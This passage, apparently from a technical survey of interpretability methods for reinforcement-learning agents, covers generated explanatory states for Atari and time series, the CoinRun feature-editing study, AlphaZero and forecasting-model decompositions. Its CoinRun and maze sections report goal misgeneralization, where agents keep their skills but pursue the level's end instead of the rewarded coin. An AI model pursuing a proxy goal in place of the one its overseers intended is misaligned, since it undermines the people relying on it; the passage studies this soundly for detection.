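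| What the agent sees | Pong | Atlantis | Q*bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frames | 14 | 108 | 64 |
| Frames from a plain VAE | −8 | 95 | 26 |
| Frames from a VAE with only the saliency-weighted error | 4 | 98 | 28 |
| Frames from the full method | 14 | 109 | 31 |

The plain VAE mostly ignored the tiny ball in Pong. Weighting by saliency recovered part of the lost score, and comparing the agent's outputs recovered the rest. In Q*bert the full method still lost more than half the score, so its synthesized states may lack things the agent uses.

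The test covers reconstructions of frames from real play, but a search can move away from them. Rupprecht and colleagues compared synthesized frames with their nearest training frames and found that 73% differed noticeably in more than a fifth of their pixels. This shows that the generator was not just copying, but the new frames may still be invalid, because a blurred or impossible frame would also differ from the training data.

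### Low oxygen and careful pedestrians

In Seaquest, the submarine must surface before its oxygen runs out. Rupprecht and colleagues synthesized states that maximized the value of each action, and many showed a nearly empty oxygen meter. "Up" is the only sensible action in such a state, but these states appeared for every action. The researchers concluded that the agent had not learned that it needed to surface. When they then watched it play several games, it died mainly from suffocation rather than collisions. This seems to be the submarine case in the survey by Atrey and colleagues.

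The games establish the flaw, but the images are weaker evidence of it. The generator learned from an agent that often ran out of oxygen, so even random samples from it may show a low meter. Rupprecht and colleagues do not report comparing the meter in optimized and random samples, which would have shown whether the low readings came from the optimization or from the generator's training data. They also synthesized critical states for an agent trained with a different algorithm, ACKTR, and these often showed low oxygen too. They had interpreted low oxygen as a sign of the first agent's ignorance, but for the ACKTR agent they interpreted it as a meaningful danger, a situation where the agent could either survive or suffocate.

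Watching agents play can be enough to find this flaw. Such and colleagues viewed videos of Seaquest agents in a grid and saw that, in every run, agents trained with three other algorithms dived to the bottom and shot fish until the oxygen ran out. Rupprecht and colleagues acknowledge that someone could find the problem in the 10,000 training frames, but argue that reviewing a handful of synthesized samples is much quicker.

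Their driving experiment has a similar weakness. They trained an agent in a simulator where pedestrians crossed the road carefully, then searched for low-value states. The samples showed cars and traffic lights but no imminent collisions with pedestrians. They suspected that the agent did not recognize this danger, and when they moved it to a simulator with distracted pedestrians, it ran people over.

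The suspicion was right, but the generator was trained on data from an environment where people did not step in front of cars. It might have failed to produce such a scene even for an agent that had learned to avoid hitting people. The missing collisions do reveal a gap in the training data, as Rupprecht and colleagues also say.

### What the generator contributes

*Feature Visualization* (Olah et al., 2017) had described this problem for image classifiers. It arranges the methods on a spectrum from unconstrained search, which produces adversarial noise, to looking through real examples. Using a learned generator is close to the real-example end. It produces the most realistic pictures, but it may be unclear which parts come from the network under study and which from the generator.

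A formula from Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes the problem precise. Let $p(x)$ be the distribution of real inputs and $s(x)$ the activation of interest. Of all distributions that reach a given average activation, the one closest to $p$ is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the search and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. If the activation depends on only one part of the input, the rest follows the real data exactly as it normally would given that part.

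Suppose an agent's score depends on whether the submarine is deep, not on the oxygen meter. Half the training frames show a deep submarine, and oxygen is low in 80% of those frames and 20% of the others. If the score is 1 for deep and 0 otherwise, and $\beta = 3$, about 95% of the synthesized frames show a deep submarine and 77% show low oxygen, up from 50% in the training frames. The synthesized frames make it look as if the agent seeks low oxygen, although the meter has no effect on its score. Rupprecht and colleagues' search does not sample from exactly this distribution, but it also favors frames that score highly and resemble the training frames.

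In a two-dimensional test, Zhou and colleagues also found that inputs with higher activations were further from the real data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance rose from 0.15 to 0.51 as the average activation rose from 5 to 7. Keeping only inputs above a cut-off gave larger distances, 0.20 and 0.62. They use "faithfulness" to mean high activation, which is a narrower meaning than matching what the network computes. They then applied the principle to the vision model DINOv3, keeping the results realistic with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step.

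The saliency weights in Rupprecht's method are another possible source of error. The method computes them with Guided BackProp, which failed the random-weights test on an image classifier. In Seaquest, the weights fell mainly on the submarine and nearby enemies, but an edge detector might also pick out small bright objects on a plain background. If the weights miss an object, the generator may draw it badly or leave it out, and a reader could wrongly conclude that the agent ignores it. The comparison of agent outputs reduces this risk for training frames.

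Realistic images are poor evidence of a capable agent. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method produced reasonable images even though the DQN agent had not learned a meaningful policy. Rupprecht and colleagues present this as a strength, but it is in effect an informal random-weights test in which the realism of the images did not depend on what the agent had learned.

### Generated states that change an action

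A related approach starts from a real frame and generates a similar one, called a counterfactual state, in which the agent would act differently. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* found only five methods of this kind. Olson and colleagues introduced one in *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2019). Their encoder learns to remove information about the agent's action from a frame, and a generator rebuilds the frame from what remains plus a chosen set of action probabilities, so changing those probabilities changes the frame. In the follow-up, *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), a method that optimized pixels directly either left the frame unchanged or covered it with "snow".

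People in the 2019 study rated the realism of frames from 1 to 6. Real frames averaged 4.97, generated frames 4.00, and frames from a simpler version that optimized in the agent's latent space 1.93. However, *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) found that the frames generated by Olson's method often didn't lead the agent to take the intended action, and notes that the method's training doesn't directly require them to.

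Their own method treats each action as a visual style. It sorts frames by the action the agent took and trains a generator to translate frames from one group to another, as other systems turn pictures of horses into zebras. The generator is trained against a second network that predicts the agent's action, without using the agent's internals. In their tests, the method changed the agent's decisions more reliably than the earlier method and helped people work out the strategies of three Pac-Man agents trained with different rewards. It can still pick up features that merely accompany an action in the training frames, so researchers have to run the agent on the new frame to tell whether the change matters.

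### Diffusion models for agents

Diffusion models can now generate game and robot scenes, but researchers have mostly used them to train or test agents, not to maximize a chosen output. *Look Back* (2026) uses one to redraw past moments of Chrome's dinosaur game as they would have looked after a different action, with random events unchanged, and trains a policy on the generated frames. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) edits a robot's camera images to predict which changes in its surroundings will make it perform worse.

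*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses Google's video model Veo to add hazards to a scene and generate what the robot does next. In one video, a robot told to grab a red block quickly touched a person's hand. When the researchers recreated the scenes with real props, they observed the predicted unsafe behaviours. Like Rupprecht and colleagues' extra games, this test shows that the fault is in the policy, not the generator.

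A generator can also hide a policy's faults. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven world models, which predict what a robot's cameras will see after each action. They chose 60 pairs of nearly identical simulated scenes where a small change, such as turning an object, made a policy succeed much less often. The world models understated the drop in success in 400 of 420 comparisons. Turning a bottle by 20 degrees cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0%, but four of the models predicted an improvement and none predicted a drop of more than 20 percentage points.

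Because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs with large drops, even random errors would understate the change more often than overstate it. But even the best model for each type of change got the direction right in only 59% to 76% of cases, compared with at least 95% for reruns of the ordinary simulator. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) describes a related fault, in which a model gives similar predictions for actions that succeed and actions that fail. A search that uses such a model to generate states could entirely miss those that a policy handles badly.

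### Sequence Dreaming

Time series lack the visual cues that let a viewer spot an impossible game frame. A synthesized engine recording may look like a plausible wavy line and still be unlike any real one. Schlegel, Keim and Sutter (2024), in *Finding the DeepDream for Time Series*, adapted activation maximization to series with one variable, in a method called Sequence Dreaming. It uses penalties and a real starting point instead of a generator. For a series $x$ of length $m$, it minimizes

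$$\frac{|S_c(x) - S^*|^2}{|S^*|^2} + \lambda_\alpha \lVert x\rVert_\alpha^\alpha + \lambda_\beta\,\text{TV}(x) + \lambda_{sm}\,\text{SM}(x)$$

The first term moves the class score $S_c$ towards a target $S^*$, typically two or three times the average in the training data, so the search has a place to stop. The second keeps readings within a normal range. With $\alpha = 6$, a reading of 1 adds 1 to the sum and a reading of 2 adds 64. The other two penalize changes between neighbouring readings:

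$$\text{TV}(x) = \sum_i |x_{i+1} - x_i|^\beta, \qquad \text{SM}(x) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_i |x_{i+1} - x_i|$$

With $\beta = 2$, total variation penalizes a sudden jump more than a gradual rise. The series 0, 0, 1, 1 has a TV of 1, while 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 has a TV of ⅓. Both have an SM of ⅓, because SM measures total movement regardless of how abrupt it is. With $\beta = 1$, also in the range Schlegel and colleagues searched, the two penalties differ only by a constant factor. The published TV formula omits the absolute-value signs, so with $\beta = 1$ it would reduce to the last reading minus the first.

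The search often starts from the real series whose activations are closest to the average. It also blurs the series, limits its range and adds noise when progress stalls. Starting from real data keeps some natural structure, but parts that don't affect the score may be left over from that example. Blurring and limiting the range also discourage sharp spikes, which may be what the classifier detects.

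### Checking synthesized series against real ones

Schlegel and colleagues tested the method on FordA, a collection of engine recordings with 500 readings each. Their network detected engine faults with 95% accuracy on the test set. They judged each synthesized series by its Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average of a dataset while allowing for the usual spread and correlations:

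$$d(a) = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. They first applied it to the network's activations just before the final probabilities:

| Series | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Real training series, range | 0.11–5.18 | 0.10–4.61 |
| Frequency-based method by Ellis and colleagues | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Gradient ascent without penalties in the loss | 13.86 | 137.74 |
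| Penalties in the loss, without SM | 3.92 | 3.54 |
| Sequence Dreaming, aimed at the class centre | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Sequence Dreaming, aimed at a high score | 8.41 | 3.53 |

By this measure, Sequence Dreaming could produce either typical or extreme members of a class. But the search directly targeted the class score, which partly guarantees a good match in the final activations. Geirhos and colleagues found the same pattern with images, where activations for synthesized and real images were similar only near the end of the network. Comparing activations in earlier layers would be a stronger test here too.

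The distances between the series themselves were much less favourable. None of the Sequence Dreaming results fell within the distribution of real recordings, and the frequency-based method came close for only one class. Schlegel and colleagues consider this comparison unsuitable because the recordings are so diverse, and suggest that the network has learned more abstract patterns.

The measure is strict, because small breaks in the usual relation between readings can produce a large distance. If two neighbouring readings normally have a correlation of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 1, raising both by 1 gives a distance of about 1, while raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 gives about 14. Such breaks may not matter to an engineer and may not be visible on a plot, but they still make the input off-distribution for the network.

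The series from Sequence Dreaming also looked completely different from those of the frequency-based method, which were more periodic, even though both reached activations typical of their class. The class score alone cannot show which series are closer to what the network detects in real recordings.

Later methods for time series emphasize realism more, usually by changing a real series until the classifier assigns it to another class. Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025), in *GenFacts*, use a VAE trained to separate the classes. On radar gestures and handwritten letters, it improved plausibility by 18.7% over earlier methods, and people rated its results the most interpretable. Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba (2026), in *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations*, pull the series towards its nearest real neighbours in the target class, after stretching or compressing time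 to align them, instead of using a generator. This preserves the temporal structure of real data, but the neighbours can also introduce patterns that the classifier never uses.

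## Saliency, synthesized images and matrix factorization on one CoinRun agent

When an interpretability method fails on a game agent, the cause may be the method or what the agent learned. Trying several methods on the same network makes these causes easier to separate. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) applied attribution, activation maximization and decomposition to one agent that plays CoinRun, then edited the agent's weights to check the findings.

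### Random levels and no memory

CoinRun is a platform game seen from the side. The player starts at the left, dodges buzzsaws and moving enemies, jumps over lava pits, and collects a coin at the end of the level, which is the only source of reward. A program generates each level's layout at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorizing a few routes.

The agent sees a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and outputs a state value and a probability for each of nine actions. If the coin is worth 1, the state value is the chance of finishing the level, discounted by 0.1% per step. Guaranteed success 100 steps away therefore has a value of about 0.90.

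Hilton and colleagues gave the network no memory, so that a person could see all the information it had to work with in a single frame. This avoids the difficulty with the Pong agent, whose memory may have held the ball's position while the researchers blurred the ball on the screen. A still image can't show movement, so the game displays the agent's horizontal and vertical speed as two grey squares in the top left corner.

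After about two billion steps of training, the agent failed fewer than one level in a hundred. Its lack of memory explained many of the failures the researchers examined. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The agent drifted too far to the right and could not avoid the buzzsaw when it reappeared.

The researchers also cut a standard design from 12 convolutional layers to 5. In the smaller network, most of the units that detect objects were in the third layer, called 2b. In the larger one, these units were spread over several layers and mixed with others that were harder to interpret. This makes the agent a favourable case for interpretability, since a standard network might have been harder to understand.

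### Attribution from a hidden layer

A pixel map shows where something matters, but not what the network detected there. Hilton and colleagues therefore applied integrated gradients to the activations of layer 2b, which has 32 channels at every position on the screen. The channels that receive attribution at a position give a clue to what the network detected there.

Let $A(x)$ be the activations of layer 2b for the screen $x$, and let $F$ be the rest of the network up to the state value, so that $V(x) = F(A(x))$. The path starts with every activation at zero and scales them all up together:

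$$\text{attribution} = A(x) \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F\big(\alpha A(x)\big)\,d\alpha$$

At each point on the path, the rate at which $F$ changes with $\alpha$ is the sum, over all activations, of the activation times its gradient. Integrating this rate from $\alpha = 0$ to $\alpha = 1$ gives the total change, $F(A(x)) - F(0)$, so the attributions sum to $V(x) - F(0)$. If $F(0)$ is 0.80 and the agent values a screen at 0.95, the scores must add up to 0.15, such as +0.20 for a coin and −0.05 for a buzzsaw. The researchers describe positive scores as good news and negative scores as bad news.

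They chose zero as the baseline because $F(0)$ was of the same order as the agent's average value. This avoids picking a neutral screen, which caused a lot of trouble in the Atari tests. But there may be no screen that produces a layer of zeros, or the scaled-down activations along the path, so the method can still depend on off-distribution behaviour. They approximated the integral with ten points.

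### Factorizing the attributions

Thirty-two channels are too many to show on one picture, so Hilton and colleagues reduced them using NMF on attributions instead of activations. They computed attributions for a few thousand screens from the agent's play and arranged these values in a table with one row per position on each screen and one column per channel.

NMF requires non-negative input, so positive attributions and the magnitudes of negative ones go into separate rows. If a position has an attribution of +0.03 in one channel and −0.02 in another, it becomes two rows, (0.03, 0) and (0, 0.02). The factorization then finds patterns of channels that affect the value together, whether they raise or lower it.

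Applying NMF to attributions rather than activations favours channels that affect the output. If a channel responded strongly to every platform but had almost no effect on the state value, NMF on activations would still give it a prominent place, while NMF on attributions would mostly leave it out. With four directions, the method picked out buzzsaws, coins, enemies moving left, and a mixture of the agent and enemies moving right. The researchers gave each direction a colour and overlaid it on every frame of whole games.

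Most of the directions were nearly one-hot, meaning each consisted almost entirely of a single channel. The factorization was therefore mainly selecting channels that were already readable. The result is weaker evidence that NMF can disentangle a network whose channels each respond to many unrelated things, which is the problem SAEs are meant to solve.

The maps were also very concentrated. In one frame, the ten largest combinations of position and channel accounted for more than 80% of the total absolute attribution. Hilton and colleagues blurred the display so that stronger attribution would appear as a larger coloured patch, which made its location somewhat less precise.

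### Clouds of colour

Activation maximization failed on the same layer. Starting from random noise, the search produced recognizable patterns for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but for the CoinRun network it gave only featureless clouds of colour. The first layer was the exception, since it detects simple patterns in both networks. Hilton and colleagues tried many changes:

- shifting the image by larger or smaller amounts between steps;
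- penalizing extreme colours such as pure red or black;
- exaggerating the activations of a real screen instead of exciting one unit;
- searching along directions found by NMF;
- retraining the agent with randomly drawn characters and objects, or with noise added to the screen;
- briefly, training the agent on adversarial examples.

The colour penalty shrank the areas of extreme colour, but none of the changes made the images noticeably more informative. The researchers did not try a generator trained on game frames, an approach Rupprecht and colleagues had used for Atari.

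Searching for real screens worked much better than synthesizing images. NMF reduced the activations of layer 2b to 16 directions this time, and each direction was illustrated with the patches of screen where it was strongest. Many of the directions had an obvious label, such as "coin", "short left-facing wall" or "left edge of box".

The real examples show that layer 2b did contain things a person could name, so the clouds reflect the limits of image synthesis on this kind of network. With synthesized images alone, Hilton and colleagues might have concluded that the layer contained nothing of the sort. They suggest that the game needs very little visual skill. A few pixels are enough to tell a coin from a buzzsaw on a real screen, and a detector based on those pixels can respond to almost anything in other images. The clouds did excite the units they were made for, but they are little help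 in working out what excites those units during play.

Some of the real examples had ambiguous labels too. The agent is always in the centre of the screen and the speed squares are always in the corner, so one channel can detect different things in different places. To find such cases, the researchers looked for the strongest example at each position separately. They found that the coin feature also responded to the speed square when the agent was running right at full speed. A label based only on the strongest patches anywhere on the screen could have missed this.

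### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

A channel that lights up on buzzsaws might still have no effect on what the agent does. To test this, Hilton and colleagues removed the buzzsaw direction $v$ from the information that layer 2b passes on. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by

$$P = I - \frac{vv^\top}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

which deletes the part of any activation that points along $v$ and keeps the rest. Because $v$ was almost one-hot, this was close to cutting a single channel. They made a second edited network in the same way, without the feature for enemies moving left, and tested each network on 10,000 levels. The table gives the share of levels each one lost to each hazard:

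| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Without the buzzsaw feature, the agent hit buzzsaws about 34 times as often but still avoided enemies as well as it had before. The second edit had almost no effect on how often the agent hit buzzsaws. It did make the agent hit more right-moving enemies, possibly because enemies can change direction. Each edit serves as a control for the other, since general damage to the network would have made the agent worse at everything.

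This is better evidence than most of the Atari heat maps had, because the researchers predicted a specific failure from the explanation and the failure happened. They had found the features through their effect on the state value, but the crashes depend on the policy, so the test also shows that the policy uses the same detectors.

The last row of the table shows the unedited agent playing a version of the game with invisible buzzsaws, where it lost 32.20% of levels to them. Removing the feature produced only about 39% of the increase in buzzsaw losses that invisibility caused. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% before other abilities suffered. The feature therefore explains only part of how the agent detects buzzsaws, and the network must have other ways of detecting them that the interface didn't display.

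### Strange signs and outlier frames

Attributions usually had the expected sign, positive for coins and negative for enemies. But on one screen, the buzzsaw feature had a positive score at one position and a negative score right next to it.

Hilton and colleagues suspect that the training levels don't determine how the network should divide credit between objects that always appear together. The end of a level always has both a coin and a long wall. Suppose the state value should rise by 2 percentage points when they come into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall, and its predictions would be equally good. A negative score for the wall would then be faithful to the network, even though the wall doesn't lower the agent's chance of success.

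The network also seemed to detect things that weren't there in some unusual frames. The researchers found two examples by looking for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the agent's value estimates implied. In one, the state value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step because a curved yellow-brown shape in the background was next to a wall and looked like a coin. In the other, it fell from 94% to 85%, apparently because the network mistook the crouching agent, grey-blue against a mottled background, for a buzzsaw.

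On the buzzsaw frame, most features had large positive and negative scores at once, and the researchers had no good explanation for this. On frames like this, much of the attribution often fell outside the directions NMF found. NMF gives every frame equal weight, so rare events have little influence on the directions. These problems weaken the account of the mistaken buzzsaw, which relies on a map from the kind of frame where the maps are strangest. Redrawing the screen with the agent in another colour would have tested that account directly.

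### The diversity hypothesis

The readable features in layer 2b correspond to objects, and the random levels vary in how they arrange objects. Hilton and colleagues suspected that these facts were connected. Their diversity hypothesis is that readable features tend to develop at a given level of abstraction, such as that of whole objects, if and only if the training data varies enough at that level. A network can memorize a few arrangements, but when it sees many it has to learn features that generalize, which are more likely to match human concepts.

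The hypothesis also fits the other layers of the CoinRun agent. The game has few graphics, and the early layers seemed mostly to have memorized combinations of colours. Its rules never change, and the later layers contained mixtures of objects that the researchers found hard to decipher.

To test the idea, they trained networks on different numbers of levels, two for each number. Two researchers then independently rated eight features from each network. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently picked out the same objects and its attributions made sense. The table averages over networks and raters:

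| Training levels | New levels completed | Features rated interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The overall rise is large, but the individual ratings are noisy. For one of the networks trained on 100 levels, one rater judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The raters could also partly guess the number of training levels, because a network that has memorized its levels has a smoother graph of state value over time. They stopped rating once the trend seemed clear, which could bias the result. Hilton and colleagues, who report these problems, call the ratings primarily illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven.

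The ratings also reflect whether networks learn sensible features more than whether the maps are accurate. The raters marked a feature down if it gave importance to background objects, which shouldn't matter in the game. But a network trained on 100 levels may use the background to tell how far it has got. In that case, a map that highlights the background is accurate but still gets a bad rating.

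The failed attempts at synthesis are partial evidence against the hypothesis. Retraining with randomly drawn objects added visual variety but did not improve the synthesized images. Hilton and colleagues suggest that diversity may matter only where the task requires the network to deal with it.

Image models provide some indirect evidence on the diversity hypothesis. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people images that excite a unit and asked them to guess which of two new images would excite it more. With real photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time for all nine models, compared with 50% by chance. Models trained on 400 million images were no easier to interpret than similar ones trained on about one million. This gives no reason to expect that adding data will keep making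 features more readable, but it does not refute the hypothesis, since a million varied photographs may already be enough. Real examples were also more helpful than synthesized images for every model, so the advantage that Hilton and colleagues found is not limited to games.

### The coin or the end of the level

Every random level has the coin at the far end, so an agent that tries to reach the coin and one that simply runs to the end would get the same reward, whether they trained on 100 levels or 100,000.

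In 2021, researchers trained CoinRun agents on levels with the coin at the end, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still dodged hazards skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a forum post by jbkjr and Langosco (2021), described the first results, and *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) developed them further. Langosco and colleagues call this behaviour goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

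According to the forum post, the network that Hilton and colleagues published did the same. Hilton replied in the comments that the agent was undoubtedly best described as trying to get to the end.

An agent can collect many coins without seeking them, because the coin is often in its way. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins, and it got the coin in 59.13% of them. A baseline that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. The agent could have done better because it dodged hazards better. Langosco and colleagues used a closer comparison, a policy that treats the coin as invisible. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than that policy would, so the coin may have attracted it slightly.

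Once researchers knew about the fault, they could easily reduce it. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour, and *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training methods that might prevent such failures. Which goal an agent will learn is still an open question in general. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained maze agents in more than 100 different ways and found that goals learned early in training could persist after the agents had trained on a new one.

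### What the attribution maps showed about the goal

On ordinary levels, the interface showed positive attribution for the coin even though the coin was not the agent's goal, so the map alone could easily mislead a reader. When jbkjr and Langosco used the same tools on levels with a moved coin, they found that the coin generally no longer had any positive attribution. The maps could therefore show a difference, but only after someone had thought of moving the coin.

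Hilton and colleagues' example of the coin and the wall can be extended to show why. Let $c$ be 1 if the coin is visible and $w$ be 1 if the end wall is visible, and otherwise 0. The table gives four ways in which a network could add 2 points when it sees both, with integrated gradients from a baseline of zero:

| Points added | Attribution with both visible (coin, wall) | Effect of a coin alone | Effect of a wall alone |
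|---|---|---|---|
| $c + w$ | (1, 1) | +1 | +1 |
| $3c - w$ | (3, −1) | +3 | −1 |
| $2w$ | (0, 2) | 0 | +2 |
| $2cw$ | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 |

Training can't distinguish these networks, because the coin and the wall always appear together. Attribution on ordinary levels would identify the third network, which ignores the coin. But it gives the same scores for the first and the last, even though a coin in the middle of a level raises the output of only one of them. Completeness doesn't distinguish them either, since the scores add up to 2 in every row.

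The decomposition was harder to interpret than the attribution. On ordinary levels, one feature clearly detected coins. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the analysis on levels with moved coins, coins appeared in several features, along with buzzsaws or patches of coloured ground. They considered this somewhat inconclusive, and Hilton's comments on the post list reasons for caution:

- Hilton's agent had trained on the original version of CoinRun, while the new levels came from a later version without the speed squares. The screens were therefore more unusual than the researchers had realized.
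- They had recomputed the NMF directions on the new levels. The old coin direction might still have had some effect, but too little for the method to select it.
- A lower score could mean that the coin detector fired less, or that it fired as before and the rest of the network made less use of it.
- Patches chosen for the strongest activation can mislead. In the original interface, all the examples for one feature contained buzzsaws, but during play the feature often responded to platforms without any.

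Langosco and colleagues drew plain gradient maps of the state value for their own agents, and the end wall was at least as prominent in them as the coin. They had the same trouble with signs, since buzzsaws sometimes appeared to be good for the agent, so they considered only the size of the scores. They concluded that the maps could show that the wall seemed more important than the coin, but not that the coin was unimportant.

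A much simpler measurement gave a clearer answer. They compared the average state value across 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. This result fits only the third of the four networks in the table above.

Even a perfect map of the state value would not have shown what the agent would do. Langosco and colleagues built levels where the agent could walk through the end wall. The state value was highest just in front of the wall, so a policy that followed it would have stopped there. Instead, the agent kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Apparently the policy had learned to move right, while the value function had learned to recognize the wall. In a comment on the forum post, Rohin Shah summarized the maps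 as showing that both the policy and the value function attend far more to the wall than to the coin. The maps don't support this claim about the policy, because those described in the post and the paper are of the state value.

This also limits what we can conclude from the buzzsaw edit. The policy and the state value share the layers that detect objects, and removing a detector changed the agent's behaviour as predicted. But they could share a buzzsaw detector without sharing a goal, and Hilton and colleagues' edits covered two hazards but not the coin.

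### Looking for the goal inside the network

A coin detector in layer 2b also doesn't guarantee that information about the coin reaches the end of the network. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied another CoinRun agent with the same fault. They trained a helper to decide when an expert should take over on levels with moved coins. A helper given the screen called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was visible and never when it wasn't. A helper given only the agent's second-to-last layer called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin in view and 13.4% without. It tended to call the expert near ledges, where the coin often was.

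Trinh and colleagues take this as a sign that the layer does not represent the coin at all. The evidence is suggestive, but a helper may rely on ledges because they are an easy cue, even if the layer contains some trace of the coin. Training a small classifier to predict the coin's position from that layer would test this more directly. If the layer has lost the information, that would be compatible with the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues found several layers earlier in a different agent.

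*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) found a goal inside a related agent, which Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese is elsewhere, the agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, so a single label such as "wants the corner" would be wrong. Mini and colleagues could predict whether the agent would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances, such as the one between the cheese and the point where the paths divide. Always guessing that it would reach the cheese was 71.4% accurate.

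Researchers looked through the 128 channels of a layer about halfway through the network and found 11 that tracked the cheese. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones from another maze. The agent's most likely action at the dividing point changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the position of the cheese.

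Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. On small mazes without cheese, this edit gave an average score of 0.647 for how readily the agent took the path to the target, and editing all 11 channels raised it to 0.695. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

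## Decomposing the activations of chess, forecasting and robot-control networks

In CoinRun, researchers could label a feature by looking at the patches of screen that activated it, because objects such as coins are easy to recognize. A forecasting model's hidden state has no corresponding pictures, and a feature in a robot's network may represent something like "about to close the gripper", which a single image doesn't show. Researchers need other ways to interpret these features.

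Whether people can name a feature, whether it predicts an outcome and whether it causes behaviour are separate questions that need separate tests. Suppose a feature fires whenever a robot arm has stalled. It has a clear name and predicts failure well, but switching it off might not get the arm moving again.

### Diagonal moves and hanging queens

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games. Its network passes the board through 20 blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) applied NMF to these activations. For each block, they stacked the activations from 10,000 positions into a table of 640,000 rows and looked for 36 factors, or 720 across all blocks.

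To interpret a factor, they shaded each square of a board by the factor's weight there. This assumes that the numbers stored for a square describe that square and its surroundings. The network's design makes this more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

Some factors were interpretable. One group marked the squares that pieces could reach diagonally, with separate factors for the player and the opponent. In the first block, these covered only moves of up to three squares towards the upper right. This is expected because each convolution passes information only between neighbouring squares, so the network needs several blocks to work out a long move. A factor in the third block seemed to count how many of the opponent's pieces could move to each square, which would help in judging exchanges. Another appeared to mark good moves for the current player, such as capturing an undefended queen.

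Most factors in the later blocks remain unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that they may have used the wrong number of factors, that the match between activations and board squares may break down, or that some factors are too complex to understand without tracing them back to earlier blocks. These later blocks are the closest to the move choice, so researchers can learn little from the readable factors about how AlphaZero finally picks a move.

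The names they did find for factors fit most of the 50 randomly chosen positions they displayed for each one. They would call an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally one that changes the input. Such tests are unusually easy in chess because a program can count exactly how many pieces attack a square. A researcher could add an attacker and check whether the factor that counts attackers grows.

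Another analysis in the same paper shows why such a test matters. McGrath and colleagues mapped how each unit's activation varied with the pieces on the board across 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games. They expected first-layer units to respond only to nearby squares. One unit centred on e4 responded to a row of pieces on d3, e3 and f3, but its map also contained rooks on a1 and a8. The row of pieces occurs mostly in certain openings, when the rooks are usually still unmoved. Someone who named the unit from its map alone might have thought it responded to the rooks too.

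### 392 ablations of a forecaster

*Dissecting Chronos* (Mishra, 2026) tested whether SAE features causally affect the forecasts of Chronos-T5-Large, a general-purpose forecasting model with 710 million parameters. The model assigns each reading in a series to one of 4,096 bins and processes the bins much as a language model processes words. Mishra trained SAEs at six points in the network, each with 8,192 features, of which 64 can be active at once.

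Mishra then set single features to zero and let the model forecast a standard set of electricity-transformer readings. The tests covered three blocks of the encoder, the half of the network that processes the past series. The table shows the increase in CRPS, an error measure for forecasts that give a range of possible values:

| Encoder block | Features tested | Median increase | Largest increase | Standard deviation |
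|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64 | 0.95 | 26.32 | 5.12 |
| 11 | 64 | 1.26 | 38.61 | 6.95 |
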